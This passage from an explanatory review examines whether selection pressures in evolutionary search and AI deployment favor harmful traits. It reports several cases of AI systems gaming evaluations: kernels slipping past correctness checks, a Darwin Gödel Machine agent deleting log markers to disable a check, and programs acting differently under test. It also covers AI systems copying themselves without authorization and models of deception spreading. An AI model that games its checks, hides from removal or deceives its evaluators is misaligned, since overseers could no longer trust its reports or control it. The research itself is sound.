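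This is the same process as survival of the flattest, but here it hinders the designer. Lehman and colleagues point out that the inert code also absorbs changes that might have improved the program, so further progress takes many more generations.

The protection depends on how errors occur. In the example, each offspring gets one change, whatever its length. In Tierra, copying usually flipped about one bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so a program of 80 instructions averaged less than 0.1 errors per copy, and one of 1,000 instructions averaged 0.4 to 1. Ray saw two communities die out soon after their most common programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. He suspects errors were accumulating too fast for any program to copy itself accurately.

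Selection can also reduce the mutation rate. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) first ran Avida at 15 fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations each. The fittest programs evolved at about 4.6 mutations per program per generation. When the researchers let the rate evolve, it settled far below this level and the programs were much less fit. In populations that started above the best rate, the rate fell past it without settling there.

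To find out why, Clune and colleagues had programs with the best long-term mutation rate compete against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The non-mutating programs won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations. If mutations occur independently, only about 1% of offspring have none at an average rate of 4.6 per offspring. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so mutating does harm immediately, while a useful mutation may take many generations to appear.

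The length of that wait mattered in a simplified version of Avida. Near-optimal mutation rates evolved when programs could improve in small steps, but not when they had to pass through a wide range of worse versions first. In one setting of the second kind, lineages with a quarter of the best mutation rate took over in 24 of 250 contests, but in none when one member of the rival lineage started already past the worse versions.

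Population-based training has a similar bias when it cuts learning rates early for a quick gain. But the bias isn't universal. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes Earl and Deem's simulation of protein evolution, in which selection favored larger genetic changes when the environment shifted faster or further.

Copying can also preserve a helpful trait. In the simulator Aevol, researchers evolved organisms that released a substance that benefited their neighbors, then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations soon stopped producing it, but some continued every time the researchers repeated the experiment. In many of these, cooperation lasted because the genes for the substance overlapped with genes essential for metabolism, so a mutation that stopped production would often have been fatal.

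### Evolutionary search with language models

In newer systems, a language model writes the variants. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, has the model modify some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually supplies. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of finding genuine solutions.

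One of these flaws came from checking a condition such as positivity at only some points. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks it only at whole numbers, x(x − 1) passes even though it equals −0.25 at x = 0.5. AlphaEvolve also exploited unreliable answers when an evaluator used a cheap language model.

Inheritance can make such a flaw more damaging. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each new program searches for an improvement on the best solution found so far. If an invalid solution gets the top score, later programs will start from it, and a valid solution with a lower score won't replace it.

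In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics processors. Its designers measured the kernels' speed and checked that their output was correct. After outside users had trouble reproducing the reported speeds, the company admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

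*EvoEngineer* (2025) retested the kernels that Sakana AI had released. The median speedup over the ordinary version fell from 1.13 to 0.82, so the typical kernel was slower than the code it was meant to replace. The number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. The original test scripts weren't public, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. A new run with the loophole closed reached a median speedup of 1.10, so the search could also find real improvements.

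*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025) presents Sakana AI's revised system, which shows language models up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for new ones. The average speedup on 200 tasks from a standard benchmark was 3.13, but excluding flawed tasks reduced it to 1.49.

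One of the flawed tasks was to compute a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The list had only one entry, so the answer was always 1. A kernel that assumed this answer ran over 120 times as fast as the standard code. But the drop from 3.13 to 1.49 doesn't measure cheating alone. Lange and colleagues excluded most of the tasks because the standard code was inefficient, and a kernel that does the task can also show a large speedup over slow code.

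*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents. Each agent can edit its own code, including its tools and the way it works through a problem, but the underlying language model stays fixed. An agent's score on a coding benchmark affects how likely it is to become a parent. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

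In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. The scoring code checked each agent's logs for special markers. One agent got a high score by removing the markers, which disabled the check without solving the problem. The researchers saw more of this behavior when agents could see the checking code.

### Gradient-trained agents game their scores too

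Agents trained by gradients also cheat, even when nobody evolves their code, so these cases don't show that selection is especially likely to produce cheating. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found that leading models given only the task description could cheat on 323 of 1,968 benchmark tasks (16%). *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites tests by the evaluation group METR in which the rate of reward hacking was 70% even when the prompt asked for a solution without shortcuts.

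The newer evolutionary cases are harder to interpret than those from older systems such as Avida, where variants came from random mutation. In the newer cases, language models write the variants, so an exploit may begin with a tendency the model already had from gradient training. Selection then determines whether later variants build on it.

Lange and colleagues' benchmark results come closest to a direct comparison between evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. On the full set of tasks, their evolutionary system did much better than Kevin-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels, but much of the evolutionary system's speedup came from flaws in the benchmark. The results don't show whether evolutionary search exploits flaws more readily, because the system also used several larger commercial models, and Lange and colleagues don't report how often Kevin-32B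 exploited the same flaws.

They also showed the models ten randomly chosen earlier kernels instead of the five best and compared the resulting speeds. Counting exploits under each condition, with equal numbers of example kernels, would help show what selection adds to the models' own tendencies.

Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution researchers for surprising stories and chose 32 of the 90 submissions. They didn't count the runs that produced nothing unusual, and they didn't ask people who train agents with gradients. The collection therefore shows that programs can survive without doing the task, but not how often this happens or which training method produces more such programs.

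*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* more systematically follows thousands of attempts by agents to improve code, and compares the scores the agents can see with their results on hidden tasks. This makes it possible to estimate how often reward hacking occurs, including in attempts not surprising enough for anyone to report.

### Which traits need copying?

We can sort the cases by whether the trait would raise the score of a single learner that is never copied. In most cases, it would. For example, the evolutionary program-repair tool GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so a version that always returned an empty list passed. Any optimizer that tried this version would have kept it, as it would a kernel that avoids its correctness check or an agent that removes the markers from its logs.

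Selection may not favor an exploit that raises scores. Another GenProg variant deleted the files that contained the correct answers, and every candidate then got full marks on the tests, including those that had deleted nothing. The variant had no advantage over the other candidates, so its high score doesn't show that file deletion would have spread.

Inert code and very low mutation rates spread because they make a program's offspring more likely to work, not because they improve the program's own score. A single learner that is never copied has no offspring to protect, although noise in its training may still favor weights that tolerate small changes. Tierra's parasites also needed copying, because their advantage was leaving more copies, and they needed neighbors to exploit.

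The Avida case combines both. A gradient learner could also learn to act differently in a test if that earned it more reward. But nobody rewarded the Avida programs for replicating faster, and Ofria was trying to prevent it. Selection favored faster programs only because they left more copies, much as copying favored cooperation among Krueger and colleagues' myopic learners.

The exploits reported for AlphaEvolve, the AI CUDA Engineer and the Darwin Gödel Machine all raised a score, so none depended on copying. Because the runs were short, this is weak evidence that traits that protect copying won't appear in such systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents, while Clune and colleagues' populations evolved for about 15,000 generations.

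Its design also gives such traits little advantage. New agents join the archive only if they can still edit code, and agents already in it stay unchanged. An agent becomes less likely to be chosen as a parent as it produces more working children, but failed children don't count against it. An agent whose code breaks easily when edited can therefore keep being chosen.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This could correct the short-sightedness that Clune and colleagues found. It would also credit an agent for passing on any trait that helps its descendants score well, including one that exploits a flawed test.

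## Natural selection among deployed AI systems: arguments and observations

The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine chose the benchmarks that determine which agents have offspring. Once companies release AI systems, many more people affect which ones spread. Customers choose among products, developers copy and modify models, and competitors imitate whatever sells. Researchers disagree about whether this is natural selection and whether it favors traits that harm people.

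### From competition to selfish traits

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, answers yes to both questions. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems vary. Companies, armies and private users want different things, so they use systems with different abilities, goals and restrictions.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing systems, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before.
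3. Some systems spread more than others, because people adopt, copy and imitate them more.
4. Competition weakens human control. Companies and countries that keep checking everything their AI systems do lose to those that check less, so people hand over more and more decisions.
5. The systems that spread most will then be those that are best at spreading, which Hendrycks expects to be deceptive, power-seeking and hard to shut down.

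Steps 1 to 3 apply the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in fitness. These conditions don't require literal reproduction. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer for better browsers, and Microsoft built its replacement, Edge, on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

The link between competition and selfish traits is harder to establish. Hendrycks compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that pays. But whether it pays depends on the penalty. If a violation earns a company 100 and the chance of discovery is 10%, breaking the law is profitable on average only when the penalty is below 1,000. If the company withdraws an agent that is caught and never copies it again,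 the law-abiding agent may well spread further.

Hendrycks calls behavior "selfish" if it helps a system propagate its own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. The definition is so broad that an AI system that takes over a person's job often meets it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also applies the term to systems that help people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to interpret.

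Natural selection can also produce cooperation, for instance between relatives or individuals that meet repeatedly. Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms may fail between AI systems and people. As with the spite effect and group selection, the result depends on which systems compete to be copied.

### Selection by people with a purpose

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. They point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions, and that breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. An aggressive dog often leaves no offspring because its owner has it killed or stops it from breeding.

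They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development differs from the standard biological case on at least three of them:

| Dimension | Standard Darwinian evolution | AI development, according to Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Deliberate changes, including complete redesigns |
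| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from unrelated systems and rival companies |
| Selection | Blind | By people who can foresee some of the results |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last dimension the most important. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. GPT-5, for example, did not come from copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. They argue that Hendrycks uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

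Competition might still push companies to breed AI systems that nobody wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition, because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They acknowledge that AI has far more uses, so regulators can't concentrate on a few known types of failure, and that its developers understand much less about how it works. They don't think either difference makes selection blind in the way that favors selfishness, since breeders selected for the traits they wanted for millennia without understanding genetics.

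A breeder who controls reproduction can still get an unwanted trait. In one of Boudry and Friederich's own examples, domesticated crops such as potatoes sometimes turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Similarly, Pilgrim and colleagues' penalty for using tokens made a population of prompts inaccurate. Boudry and Friederich also stress that a domesticated AI system isn't necessarily safe, because an army could breed AI systems to kill.

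Another objection is that an intelligent system could work out which traits its developers are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide selfish motives only if it already had them, so deception can't explain how selfishness arises. They add that in a Darwinian version, selfishness would have to grow over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

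The Avida programs that stopped copying themselves during a test weaken this answer, because they had no motives to hide. A careful breeder can respond, as Charles Ofria eventually did, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

### The debate over evolvable AI

In 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. They warn that current research is moving towards ecosystem scenarios.

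Boudry replied in a letter to the journal, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, and at greater length in an online essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In the essay, he disputes one of his opponents' main examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine. He argues that it is a case of selective breeding, because people choose its coding benchmarks and none of its agents reproduces outside the experiment.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI systems become harder to control as they become more capable. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers select animals and plants for traits such as milk or fur that don't affect control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control, which shows that skill alone doesn't create a desire to escape. But chess programs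 can only choose moves, so they provide little evidence about agents that can write software and use the internet.

Another disagreement concerns who does the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and Müller and colleagues say this looks more like ecology than farming. A company may select for obedience, but online platforms may then select for engagement and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry compares these users to the thousands of farmers and dog owners who bred animals without any central plan. Because the users want different things, the systems might be less likely to all evolve in the same direction.

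*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers the letter by putting more emphasis on testing. Developers judge complex systems mainly by their behavior, which makes rare failures easy to miss. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a million uses would produce about 100. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* agrees that judging systems by their behavior is risky but notes that breeders have nearly always judged animals by what they could observe.

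Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which the systems broke into computers to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. But it could allow evolution to begin if copies vary, pass on their differences and survive at different rates without human control.

Both sides expect such a population to be hard to remove, because imperfect control selects for resistance. Suppose a million copies of a program are running, and 100 of them have a feature that helps them hide. Each cleanup removes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of those with the feature. After three cleanups, about 13 copies remain, and about 12 of them have the feature. If these multiply again, the next cleanup will be much less effective.

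Boudry and Müller et al. draw different conclusions about the danger. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good, and points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Müller et al. argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, regulators should plan for the worst case that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that too much caution also does harm, citing opposition to nuclear energy and genetically modified crops, but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

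### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of these disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on what AI systems do. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar or cannabis for more of its active ingredient. Nobody disputes what happened to the plants, but Boudry thinks that describing them as manipulating their breeders adds nothing, because the breeders' wishes already explain the result.

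The word "selfish" causes the most confusion because it is defined in different ways. Boudry and Friederich call a system that understands its own situation selfish if its continued existence is one of its goals regardless of what its designers want. If a company keeps an assistant that flatters users because users like it, the assistant needn't have its own survival as a goal. But it fits Hendrycks's definition if the flattery harms users while helping the assistant spread.

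*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich and argues that AI is under selection to please its users, not to dominate them. It also warns that chatbots have encouraged people's delusions, in some cases contributing to psychosis or suicide. Selection can therefore favor harmful systems without favoring a desire for power. In *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, published in *Philosophy of Science*, the philosophers Ramsey and Tao also reject the focus on selfishness.

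A similar dispute about "deception" is partly factual. Boudry reserves the word for false signals that help the deceiver survive or reproduce, and argues that a language model in use gains no such benefit because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives. Whether this is true depends on how its developer chooses models. If a company tests two versions and keeps the one with better user ratings, a version that wins by falsely reassuring users spreads because of its deception, even though the company is still acting as a breeder.

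Other disagreements are mainly about facts: how soon AI systems could sustain themselves without people, how often testing would miss a harmful trait, and how much damage a feral population could do. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators will find it hard to use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the model itself and also the capacity of the system around it to evolve.

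### When deceiving the evaluator increases fitness

Hendrycks notes that only appearing useful can also help a product spread. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, turns this idea into a model. AI programs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. That allocation is the program's fitness, f. Each program has a capability component, c, and a deception component, d, and

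f(c, d) = f_C(c) + f_D(d)

where f_C is the fitness it gains from being useful and f_D the fitness it gains from manipulating its evaluators. Harris proves that, under certain conditions, the population's averages of both f_C and f_D approach the highest values its programs can reach.

The proof first has to show that average fitness rises at all. If every program designs a single successor that is worse than itself, fitness keeps falling, because there are no better programs to select. Harris therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least a fixed chance η of producing a "locked" copy, which produces only identical copies of itself. This preserves good designs, and locked copies with nearly the highest possible fitness eventually take over.

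Two more assumptions ensure that deception rises along with capability. The first is that a program's fitness is the sum of the contributions from capability and deception. The second is that programs inherit the two components independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 4, some lineage can eventually combine them for a total of 14. A population whose average fitness approaches 14 must be close to the maximum on both components.

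Harris doesn't work out what happens without these assumptions, but a simple example shows what can. Suppose the components are linked, so that programs can only be honest, which gives them 10 units of fitness from capability, or deceptive, which gives them 7 from capability and 4 from deception. Selection favors the deceptive type, 11 to 10, and the population becomes less capable. If deception added only 2, selection would favor the honest type, 10 to 9. Selection maximizes total fitness in both cases, but it no longer raises both components.

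The contributions of capability and deception to fitness may also not be additive. Suppose a program gets 10 units of fitness from capability and would get 4 more from deception, but evaluators give it nothing if they catch it deceiving them. If the chance of getting caught is p, a deceptive program's average fitness is 14 × (1 − p), which is higher than an honest program's 10 only if p is below about 29%. At 40%, it is 8.4, so selection favors honesty.

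That protection could disappear if more capable programs deceive more skillfully. Selection would then favor honesty at first and deception later. For example, with a capability contribution of 20 and a 10% chance of getting caught, a deceptive program earns an average of 21.6, compared with 20 for an honest one.

If capability and deception always increase fitness, and programs inherit them independently, the fittest combination has the most of both, whether their contributions add or multiply. This result requires that deception still increase fitness at high levels of capability, and that lineages be able to combine the two.

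Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the incentive to deceive human evaluators, but not the incentive to cheat on the tests. The evolved graphics kernels that bypassed a correctness check did so in this kind of automatic evaluation.

A single gradient learner rewarded by the same evaluators would also gain from manipulating them, so the model doesn't show that selection favors deception more than gradient training does. The proof describes only what happens in the long run, so it doesn't indicate how quickly deception would spread.

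### What happened to systems that people used

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored the older model for paying users after many people objected. This looks like a difference in survival between two variants caused by user preference, which is only one part of evolution by natural selection. OpenAI had designed and trained GPT-4o, and its managers decided to bring it back. The episode also doesn't show which trait mattered, since users may have valued the model's style, its familiarity or its fit with the way they worked.

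Restoring a model keeps it in use longer but doesn't produce a new generation. For a trait to evolve, later models must also have more of it because earlier models with the trait were more successful. Developers can produce the same increase by reading complaints and training the next model differently.

The Price equation separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes between parents and offspring. Suppose a company offers two assistants that score 8 and 4 for warmth, each used by half its customers, so the average user gets a warmth of 6. If three-quarters of the customers move to the warmer one, the average rises to 7. The company then trains new versions of both assistants to be 1.5 points warmer, which raises the average to 8.5. An outside observer sees an increase of 2.5 points, but only 1 point comes from customers choosing among existing assistants. The other 1.5 come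 from the company's design decisions, though customers' preferences may have prompted them.

The same doubt applies to sycophancy, which *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* attributes to selection. If people rate flattering answers highly and developers reward a model for those ratings, gradient training will make the model more flattering without any competition between models. To show that selection added to this, researchers would have to find that, among deployed models, the more flattering ones later had more users or more modified copies.

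By contrast, Boudry observes that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, and that newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. This suggests that visible deception is a commercial disadvantage. But retraining changes a model rather than selecting among models, and companies can only correct behavior that they detect. The better scores could mean that models are more honest, or partly that their remaining dishonesty is harder to detect.

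Theoretical models can't yet settle how much companies' decisions matter. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how people and AI systems adapt to each other, but it notes that its framework omits, among other things, selection by the organizations that develop and deploy AI. In GPT-4o's case, such an organization made the final decision.

Public collections of modified models or prompts would be a better place to look for selection, because many people can copy them without the original developer's permission. Researchers could record which versions have descendants, measure a trait such as flattery in each version and its descendants, and use the Price equation to separate change due to selection from change between versions and their descendants. They would need to include versions that nobody copied, since a list of popular models leaves out those that selection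 removed.

A trait might spread among deployed AI systems only because it comes with something else, such as a lower price. A company could test directly whether customers' choices favor flattery by creating versions of a system that differ only in how much they flatter users and assigning them at random to customers in two groups. In one group, it would build the next generation from the versions customers used most, and in the other, from versions picked at random. The same automatic procedure would make the changes in both groups, so that no designer could respond to the results. If flattery increased more in the first group, customers' choices would be the cause.
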